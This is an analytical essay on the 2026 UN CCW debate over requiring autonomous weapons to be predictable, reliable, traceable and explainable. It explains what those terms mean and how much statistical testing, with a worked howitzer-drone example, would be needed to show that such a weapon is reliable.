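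On 2 September, Ireland answered the argument from existing law by calling IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". Together with the ICRC, it pointed to the CCW's own protocol on mines and booby traps, which restates general rules and then adds restrictions specific to those weapons. Ireland noted that these restrictions include technical design specifications that general IHL does not contain. This is a good precedent because the parties to that protocol had already accepted, for a much simpler weapon, that a treaty on the law of war may set design requirements. Pakistan had argued at the GGE's session in March that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet the challenges of this century, not whether its wording has appeared in IHL before (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

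At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued for common standards because it feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the application of international law. For example, two states might both promise human control over their howitzer drones, but one might accept an error rate that the other would consider reckless. The clause would have given them a shared list of qualities to argue about without setting an acceptable rate. That was much less than Austria hoped for, though it would have provided more common ground than leaving each state to its own methods.

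Norway's reassurance that the paragraph was "expressly couched in non-binding terms" was true of the document under discussion, but some supporters openly wanted the recommendations to become law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already said so in March. A government that opposed a treaty therefore had reason to care about the wording of even a non-binding recommendation.

The representative of the Philippines saw two camps among the delegations. One held that IHL is the only law that should govern LAWS and that any measures need only comply with it, while the other held that such complex weapons need further guardrails. This division is deeper than the dispute over the four terms, but not every critic of the clause was in the first camp. Britain and India, for example, both wanted to drop or change particular words while keeping much of the content.

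In March, the United States refused to accept the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella, who coordinates Reaching Critical Will, linked this position to the American military's use of AI for targeting and to the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, whose terms of use barred its model from fully autonomous weapons. Her comment concerned a different provision and came almost six months before the clause disappeared, so it is weak evidence of American motives regarding the clause. The reasons the United States gave in open session were legal.

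### What a qualifier could have settled

States spent much of the debate disputing the word "adequately", but it would have satisfied only some of the critics. The table lists the objections states raised in the two open debates, as transcribed by the United Nations.

| State | Objection | Would "adequately" or "sufficiently" have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Nobody can guarantee predictability without a qualifier | Yes |
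| United Arab Emirates | The terms have no agreed definitions and should not become absolute technical requirements | Mostly; the definitions would still be missing |
| Britain | "Predictable" needs a qualifier; "traceable" is close to "explainable" | Yes for "predictable", no for "traceable" |
| India | "Explainable" and "traceable" are not IHL terms and have no common interpretation | No, though it would have helped with "predictable" and "reliable" |
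| Israel | "Explainable" and "traceable" are unclear; IHL does not require certainty about effects | For the part on operation only |
| United States | The paragraph lacks a link to the IHL rules on attack; the clause's terminology raises further concerns | No |
| Russia | The terms have no definitions | No |
| China | The three terms intrude on national jurisdiction | No |

A qualifier sets how much of a quality a weapon should have. It doesn't resolve the objections of delegations that don't know what the quality is, or that think no international text should require it. This is why the Chair's partial repair on 3 September gained so little support, and placing the qualifier before "predictable" as well would probably not have saved the clause by itself.

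A shorter clause might have had a better chance. On 2 September, Israel proposed wording under which LAWS would identify, select and engage targets in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner". India was willing to work on those two terms, the Emirates wanted much the same, and a phrase like Australia's could have linked the clause to IHL. Russia would still have wanted a definition of predictability, but it had offered to help write one, and Nottingham University submitted a draft to the meeting the next day. If China objected only to the part on effects, a shorter clause would have resolved that objection too. This assessment relies on what delegations said in open session. They may have taken harder positions in private, and Israel did so publicly on 3 September, when it backed deleting the whole clause.

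Supporters of the clause would have had to give up explainability and traceability, which matter most after an attack, to keep predictability and reliability, which matter most before one. Pakistan could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, and Peru had warned that it would ask for "explainable" to be restored if others began removing terms.

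## What do "predictable" and "reliable" mean for a weapon that selects targets?

Russia was right that the clause did not define its terms. But the standard engineering definition of reliability has long been the probability that a system performs its required function without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated time or number of uses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence.

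A weapon's measured reliability depends on what counts as a failure. The howitzer drone fails if it attacks a tractor. It also fails, with less danger to civilians, if it flies over a howitzer without reacting. If it attacks a disused howitzer on a village war memorial, the software has recognised the object correctly, but the drone has struck a civilian object. Two test teams could watch the same flights and report different reliabilities because only one of them counted the attack on the memorial as a failure.

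Reliability also depends on where a weapon is used and who uses it. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, notes that a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when a marine keeps the sand out. Wood concludes that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, because a single score for the weapon would leave out most of what matters.

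If each use independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n uses is (1 − p)^n. For example, if a drone mistakes one tractor in fifty for a howitzer and flies over a village with thirty tractors, the chance that it mistakes none of them is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The 2% error rate per tractor therefore gives about a 45% chance of at least one error.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI components without evidence that they fail independently, and the same caution applies to repeated uses of one component. If the thirty tractors are all the same model, the software will probably treat them alike. In the extreme case there is a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of thirty. The average number of mistakes is 0.6 whether or not the errors are independent, but an officer planning a single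 flight would want to know which case applies.

### Two senses of predictability

A weapon can be called "predictable" because it behaves consistently, doing the same thing in the same circumstances and doing in the field what it did in tests. It can also be called predictable because its users know enough to foresee its effects in a particular place. The clause of 2 September covered both meanings in its parts on operation and effects.

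IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a 2016 essay, called for a definition of predictability and pointed out that engineers had traditionally judged weapons by their reliability. In August 2019, the ICRC distinguished the two in a working paper for the GGE, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. The paper treated reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It then divided predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome.

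In September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of the subject by Arthur Holland Michel. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable, and said it was unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate threshold.

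A landmine can be predictable in some senses but not in others. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The engineer who designed a pressure mine knows exactly how it works, and it responds to the same weight in the same way. But the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step on it or when. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in this way because they are triggered by their surroundings.

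An officer can therefore make the howitzer drone more predictable without changing its software, by sending it over an empty valley for ten minutes instead of a farming district for a day. As the ICRC told the GGE in 2019, limits on the task, place, time and area all make the consequences easier to foresee. The rolling text's limits on area, duration and number of engagements thus provided some of the predictability that the clause required of the weapon.

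It is less clear how much the officer has to foresee. The ICRC holds that commanders must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This does not require the officer to know which howitzer the drone will hit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that people may want to anticipate a particular indicator and often don't need to anticipate everything an AI system does. For the officer, that indicator is harm to anything other than a lawful target.

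Later papers define predictability in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how well someone can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as the wider term and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It counts a system as predictable if the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. For example, the system should be right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

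A measure of this kind would be useful to the howitzer drone's operators. They could set the drone to attack only when the software's confidence exceeded 95%, but the setting would protect the tractors only if the confidence figures were accurate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose AI models, none of them in weapons, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

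### How reliability and predictability come apart

A system can be consistent without succeeding. For one of their formulas, Rabanser and colleagues run the same task many times, find the proportion of successes p, and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)². A system that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. A system that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0.

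Wood's example of a weapon that behaves consistently but has bad results is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. It generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If it is fired into an area with both, it may well destroy the civilian one, and anyone who knows how it works could predict this. In Wood's phrase, such missiles "predictably misbehave", and the fault lies with the people who fired them there.

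Suppose the howitzer drone is wrong about only one object in a thousand, but nobody knows what causes the errors. It might be a certain irrigation pump, or any trailer seen against low sun. This drone makes fewer mistakes than a missile fired among civilian transmitters, but its mistakes are harder to prevent. An officer can look for civilian transmitters and hold the missile if there are any, but can't avoid a danger that nobody has identified. If the pumps are the cause, the error rate may also be higher than one in a thousand in a valley full of them. Rabanser and colleagues report that safety engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

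The rule on precautions is another reason for this preference, because people can do far more to spare civilians when they know what causes an error than when they know only how often it happens. Autonomous systems in general are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", according to UNIDIR's announcement of another report by Holland Michel, on data and risk.

Wood holds that a system must at least be predictable before anyone can call it reliable, whereas the ICRC thought a system could carry out a function reliably without being predictable in its effects. They disagree partly because they mean different things by reliability. The ICRC was assessing the machine, which can consistently recognise howitzers correctly even when its user has no idea what will happen next. Wood was concerned with a particular person's use of the machine, and that person can hardly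 rely on it without knowing what it will do.

According to *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), one speaker doubted that a focus on predictability would do much to reduce "awful outcomes". The missile example partly supports this doubt, since a perfectly predictable weapon can still destroy a civilian transmitter. But this is a reason to ask for other safeguards as well as predictability, because someone who wants to avoid the transmitter still needs to know what the missile will home in on.

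### Why a learned classifier is harder to specify

A pressure mine's fuze fires when the load on it exceeds a set weight. An engineer can write that rule down, test it over a range of weights and temperatures, and list the ways it might fail. Some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears, use an equally simple rule to attack radars, comparing a radio signal with a stored signature. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally used software with simple rules like these. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) puts the vast majority of the AI in weapons in the same class, but notes significant efforts to introduce neural networks.

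The howitzer drone recognises its targets with a neural network, and nobody wrote the rule it applies. Its developers collected images, labelled the howitzers in them, and adjusted the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly matched the labels. The specification is the word "howitzer" and a large collection of examples, rather than a weight in kilograms. Whether a howitzer counts when it is under a tarpaulin or missing its barrel depends on what the people who labelled the images happened to decide.

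Testing is harder as well. A fuze responds to one quantity, but an image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. They cannot safely assume that an untested image will give a similar result to the tested images it resembles. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input to a modern network may produce chaotic changes in the output, and typically no formal theory guarantees its behaviour. Testers also cannot list the likely mistakes by imagining those a tired gunner would make, because image-recognition systems make mistakes that, in the ICRC's words, "a human never would".

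Consistency is also less reassuring here than it is in a fuze. A fixed network should give practically the same answer for the same image, but a drone in flight never receives exactly the same image twice. The light changes, the drone banks, or the enemy drapes a net over a gun barrel. The surroundings may also differ from those in the training images. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

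The network may also change. Developers will retrain it when they find errors, so an officer who trained on last month's version may be launching a weapon with different weaknesses. Pan and colleagues insist that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons whose functioning can change after activation.

### What traceability and explainability add

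Reliability and predictability concern what the weapon will do, while the clause's other two terms concern finding out why it did something. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain told the GGE that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning but are widely used technical terms.

Britain used "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached an output. For the drone, this would require records of the training images, the software version, the mission settings, the camera picture and the network's score for the object the drone attacked. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys any record it has not transmitted, so its designers have to plan for traceability from the start.

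These records help investigators assign responsibility, and they can also be used to measure reliability in the field. Suppose an army learns that its drones have hit four tractors. To calculate an error rate, it also needs to know how many tractors the drones flew over without attacking, so the logs would have to cover uneventful flights too. Pan and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI incident reports in general, which describe failures but seldom record how much people used the system.

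Explainability is the degree to which people who rely on a system can understand the reasons for its output. An explanation of the drone's choice might show which parts of the image contributed most to the score. If those were the barrel and the gun carriage, the testers have some reason for confidence. But if the churned mud around the wheels contributed most, the network is relying on mud and may also select a tractor in a muddy field. Test results might not reveal this problem until the drone reached a muddy farm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* treats explainability as a way to control certain risks, and warns that failures will be harder to diagnose without it.

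An officer choosing from a ranked list can use an explanation to see that the software has picked out mud, and reject the suggestion. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that a person overseeing an opaque object-identification system can still prevent the consequences of a mistake, whereas the same system inside an autonomous weapon could lead to mistaken engagements that nobody foresaw. No one reads an explanation between the drone's selection and its attack, so it can help only the testers beforehand and the investigators afterwards.

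Lawyers disagree about how much explanation a weapon needs. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* supports a legal requirement that weapons be explainable, which would rule out some kinds of system and give national weapon reviews something to examine. Wood argues that armies already use dogs and people, which are also opaque, and find many of them highly reliable. But armies have much more experience of how dogs and soldiers go wrong than of how neural networks do.

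An explanation can also mislead. Pan and colleagues point out that an AI system that gives its reasons in words may produce a fluent explanation after it has already reached its answer, and that it can reach a correct answer through an invalid argument. Explainability therefore supplements testing but cannot replace it.

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones as military. It classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly, whatever the mix, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 99% accurate.

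If the weapon searches a district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, it flags 99 of the military vehicles and 1% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is another 99. Half of the vehicles it flags are therefore civilian. In general, if b is the military share of the vehicles, the civilian share of the flagged vehicles is 0.01(1 − b) / [0.01(1 − b) + 0.99b].

| Military share of the 10,000 vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of all flags |
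|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The software and its accuracy are the same in every row, and only the traffic differs. "99% accurate" is therefore a claim about reliability only if the manufacturer also states the mix of objects, the other conditions and the number of uses. At a minimum, the manufacturer needs to give separate rates for detection and false alarms. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes both a high probability of detection and an adequate rate of false alarms in its account of reliability.

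An officer working from a ranked list may tolerate a screen on which half the flags are wrong, if there is time to check each one. The drone attacks what it flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the first hundred it passes, since the chance of no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Engineers can reduce the false flags by raising the score a vehicle needs before the software flags it. Suppose this cuts the false flags to 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and that the software now catches only 80% of the military ones. In the district where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, it flags 80 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so the civilian share of flagged vehicles falls from half to 11%. But it misses 20 military vehicles instead of one, and some of those may go on to shell a town.

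### Who would decide what is "adequate"?

Engineers can measure the trade-off between missing howitzers and striking tractors, but they have no special authority to decide what balance is acceptable. IHL leaves the judgement about a particular attack to the officer, who cannot run thousands of test flights first and has to rely on the defence ministry's figures. In practice, the ministry would have to approve the weapon for stated conditions, with stated error rates, and the officer would have to check that the mission fits those conditions. The clause gave no acceptable error rate, and nobody proposed one in the open debates, so each government would have set its own.

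Civilian engineers have numerical targets for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These targets would be hard to apply to a weapon. A regulator can treat every death in an airliner as a failure, but a weapon may kill people when it works as intended. The enemy is also trying to make the weapon fail.

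Comparing the weapon with the alternatives has a better basis in the law, because the rule on precautions requires those that are feasible. The drone's error rate looks worse if the officer could destroy the howitzers with an observer and a guided shell at less risk to the farmers, and better if the only alternative is to shell the whole valley. However, an attack is not lawful just because the alternative is worse. Wood would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, rather than a machine alone with a human alone. The figures for this are hard to get because, as GCSP notes, militaries are not open about performance problems.

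The answer also depends on how lawyers classify the error. If a struck tractor counts as incidental harm, the officer may weigh it against the military advantage, so destroying a very dangerous howitzer can justify a higher error rate. If the weapon makes mistakes so often that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, it is indiscriminate, and the value of the target cannot justify using it.

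The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. It describes them as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain. That word raises the same question that "adequately" did in September, which is how much is enough. Negotiators who took up the proposal would have to decide whether to settle that in the treaty or leave it to the ministry or the officer.

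## How much testing would show that such a weapon is reliable?

Suppose a defence ministry decides that the howitzer drone is "adequate" only if it attacks the wrong object on fewer than 1 flight in 100. Testers cannot measure the drone's exact failure rate, because they see only a small sample of the flights it might make. But they can fly it enough times that a drone with a failure rate above the limit would very probably fail at least once.

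### Setting up the trials

The testers first write down the function and the operating conditions, for example finding and attacking towed howitzers by day, over open farmland, without jamming. Then they define failure, which here includes attacking the wrong object, missing a howitzer, and continuing an attack after the operator has called it off. Each kind of failure needs its own limit and its own trials. A trial provides evidence only about errors the drone could have made in it, so flights over a valley without tractors can't show how often the drone would mistake a tractor for a howitzer.

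The mix of trials matters as well as their number. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while a colleague who reverses the proportions reports 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four, which makes the right figure for that country 90.7%. Both testers could have reached it by weighting their results to match that ratio. A ministry can do the same for its drone if it records the results for each kind of object separately and estimates how often the drone will meet each kind in a given valley. In a war, that estimate is partly guesswork because the enemy decides where to put its howitzers.

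Finally, the testers choose a confidence level, usually 95%. This means that a drone at or above the 1% limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A drone that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

### The zero-failure rule

The chance of completing n independent flights without a failure is again (1 − p)^n, where p is the drone's failure rate. The testers want this chance to be no more than 5% for a drone exactly at the limit:

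(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

They take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the drone has to complete 299 flights without a failure. The required number is close to 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many flights.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
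|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same formula to self-driving cars and note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. A ministry that used the same level could announce after 69 flights that its drone had met the 1% limit. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without its confidence level.

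The rule applies only if there are no failures. If the testers allow one failure, the chance of one failure or none, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), must be at most 5% for a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. For a limit of 1%, this takes 473 flights, and allowing two failures takes 628. The testers have to choose the number of flights and allowed failures in advance. If they plan 299 flights, see one failure and carry on to 473, a drone at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

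The longer test is also less likely to reject a good drone. A drone that fails on only 1 flight in 1,000 fails a tenth as often as this limit allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights and being rejected. Under the plan that allows one failure in 473 flights, its chance of rejection falls to about 8%.

### Earlier results from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced much harder versions of this problem long before the Geneva talks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined a possible shortcut, fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling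 failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would alone take some 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels anyone could claim with scientific justification were "relatively modest".

Kalra and Paddock reached a similar result for cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% better than people would take about 5 billion miles, or about 225 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" before putting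 the cars on sale.

Driverless cars have covered such distances only through commercial service. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Injuries are more common than deaths, so useful comparisons of injury rates came much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study covering 7.1 million driverless miles, in which the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark.

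By these standards, the howitzer drone is easy to test. A limit of 1 wrong attack in 1,000 flights is far less demanding than any in civil aviation, and a large army could carry out 2,995 test flights. It is harder to decide which conditions of use those flights represent.

### Terrain, weather and repeated flights

Flying 299 times without a failure supports a claim only about the drone's average failure rate across the conditions tested. Suppose the ministry wants the drone to meet the 1% limit in every combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five models of howitzer. Testing those 60 combinations would take 17,940 flights, or 179,700 for a limit of 0.1%. If the testers instead spread 299 flights over the 60 combinations, they would have about five for each, and five flights without a failure rule out only a failure rate above 45%. A drone that failed on a third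 of its flights against one model of howitzer in snowy forest would still have a 13% chance of completing all five without a failure.

Requiring a perfect record in every combination would also reject drones that are well within the 1% limit. Even a drone that fails in only 0.1% of flights would have practically no chance of completing 17,940 flights without a failure. The ministry would have to allow some failures, which would require even more flights, or assume that some conditions have the same effect across combinations. If rain does roughly the same harm in every terrain, for example, testers can estimate its effect once. This would save many flights, but testers would need to check the assumption.

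A real weapon would face far more than sixty combinations. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions. It therefore warns against repeating tests under the same conditions, because repetition shows how much a system varies under those conditions but not how it performs under others.

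Near-identical trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the testers reach 300 flights by making ten passes over each of 30 guns in one afternoon. If the ten passes over a gun always turn out alike, the testers have only 30 independent results, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%. In practice, the equivalent number of independent results will usually lie between 30 and 300. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run has failed. Assessors then have to justify their beliefs about that probability too.

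### What simulation can add

At 30 flights a day, 2,995 live flights take about 100 days and 29,956 take nearly three years. The testers need a range, real howitzers, moving vehicles and the right weather. They can remove the warhead and recover the drone, but then they learn less about the final seconds of an attack. They can't test the weapon on real farmers, and they can only guess at the decoys and jamming an enemy will use.

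Testers can run thousands of simulated flights overnight, including situations too dangerous to stage. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated episodes in which the driving software Autoware Universe crashed at roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the software correct information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the experiment tested how the software planned its driving but not how well it recognized what was around it. For the howitzer drone, recognition is the part most in doubt, and testing it in a simulator would require artificial images realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real camera images.

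If the simulated tractors are too clean, or the simulated light is too even, the drone will make fewer mistakes in simulation than over a real farm. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls the result "false confidence". A failure that happens only in simulation wastes the developers' time but doesn't endanger anyone.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a simulator against a limited number of real trials. In its worked example, a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The testers will accept the simulator if they are 95% confident that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but they are only 83% confident. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises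 this only to 91%, so they improve the simulator. The improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate that the near-miss rate is between 2.69% and 2.98%.

That narrow range reflects only the sampling error inside the simulator. The simulator itself may be wrong by up to the tolerance of two percentage points. That may be acceptable for a near-miss rate of about 3%, but it is twenty times the drone's limit of 0.1%. Tightening the tolerance takes more live trials, which simulation was supposed to reduce. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1% also has a 61% chance of completing 500 live flights without a failure, so testers might have no live failures to compare with the simulator's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with rare failures, and say that testers also need evidence about the simulator's physical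 models and how well its developers built it.

A real drone and its simulated counterpart can also fail equally often but in different situations. The real one may misidentify tractors at dusk and the simulated one at noon. A better check is to reproduce each live flight in the simulator and compare the software's scores for the same objects, moment by moment. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a way to bound, with a stated confidence, how far simulated behaviour departs from real behaviour. Such a bound is probably easier to obtain for how a drone flies than for how a howitzer looks under a net.

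The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation where practical, and using government-owned simulators so that the developer does not control the test. It says simulation should complement live testing, never replace it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, describes testing the software alone, then with the real hardware, then as part of the whole system, and finally in the real world.

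Simulators are also good for finding failures. But if an algorithm searches for the scenes most likely to fool the drone, the proportion of failures it finds is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Fixing those failures may not lower that rate much either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. They find that neither targeted scenarios nor random sampling is always the better way to improve safety. A ministry that wants to state a failure rate needs random sampling, or results weighted to match real use.

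### After a software update

All this evidence comes from the version of the drone that the testers flew. In conventional software, an engineer who changes one rule can often trace which functions depend on it. Retraining a neural network changes many of its internal numbers at once, so a correction that stops the drone from attacking tractors may also change how it classifies howitzers under nets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) groups retraining with hardware changes, new cities and new seasons, because after any of them it is uncertain how far the old evidence still applies.

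When the software changes, engineers rerun the old tests on the new version, which is called regression testing. This is inexpensive with recorded images and simulated flights. But testers should compare individual cases as well as totals. Two versions might each get 10 images in 10,000 wrong, though not the same 10, and the totals would not show the new mistakes.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less useful over time, because developers who see the results will adjust the software to pass them. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore calls for test data that are independent of the training data and regularly updated. New live evidence is harder to collect. If developers retrain the network every month and the ministry wants 2,995 live flights of each version, the testers will still be flying the first version when the fourth arrives. The ministry then has to limit updates, accept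 fewer live flights, or let armies use versions tested mostly in simulation.

Test evidence can go out of date even when nobody updates the system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that many assume a stable system, but an AI agent that remembers earlier tasks is no longer quite the system that testers examined. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their subject is closer to decision-support software than to a drone with a fixed network, but an expiry condition would suit the drone too. Its test evidence could expire, for example, when the enemy starts using a new kind of camouflage.

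### Ways to need fewer trials

The zero-failure rule ignores anything the ministry knew before the first flight. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the test results. In the conservative version, assessors state only a limited belief and then calculate with the least favourable assumptions compatible with it. Suppose they start with confidence θ that the drone's failure rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is no more than p. After n flights without a failure, their confidence is at least

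θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If testers start out 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, they need 1,731 clean flights to be 95% confident that it is no more than 0.1%, instead of the 2,995 the simple rule requires. If they start out 50% confident, they need 3,270. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the initial belief, which the ministry has to defend with evidence from earlier models or component tests.

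This method can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed for cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem, and in one comparison the required distance was 69 million miles instead of 275 million. But for the stricter claims in an extended version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the required distances remained "prohibitively high".

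Evidence from old conditions can also count towards reliability in new ones, but it counts for less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven safely through the winter, and assessors who are 90% confident that it will be no more likely to fail in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Their method assumes that the car has not changed, and they leave software updates to future work. An army would also find it hard to be 90% confident that a weapon will be no more likely to fail next season, because the enemy will be trying to make it fail.

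A different answer is to field the weapon in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers limit the early use of self-driving cars and extend it as the cars build a record of safe operation. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a similar approach, task-based certification, which approves a system for limited tasks first.

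The army could fly the howitzer drone over farmland with its weapon locked, record what it would have attacked, and have people check the images. This would show how the drone responds to tractors without putting farmers at risk. Using the drone in an empty desert before moving it to farmland would not provide that evidence, even if it made no mistakes in the desert. After a real strike, there may also be nobody on the ground to see what the drone hit.

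RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a stronger case for early use, arguing that imperfect cars would improve faster on the road and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. This argument applies poorly to weapons, because road users as a group bear the risk of early mistakes but also benefit from the later safety, while the farmers in the valley may get only the risk.

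The ministry could also drop the absolute limit and test whether the drone does better than soldiers at the same task. The guidebook lists human performance standards of this kind among its methods. If soldiers attack the wrong object in 2% of comparable trials, 149 flights without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the drone's rate is lower. But if the drone's true rate is 1.6%, a fifth lower than the soldiers', the test needs about 2,700 flights by Kalra and Paddock's formula, and the drone would still have only a 50% chance of passing.

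Both figures were calculated as if the soldiers' 2% were known. The ministry would have to measure it by sending soldiers through the same valleys, in the same light, with the same tractors, and because that measurement would be uncertain, it would need more drone flights. It would also have to decide whether to compare the drone with a rested observer who has time to look twice or with a tired gunner under fire, since the drone could easily do better than the gunner but worse than the observer.

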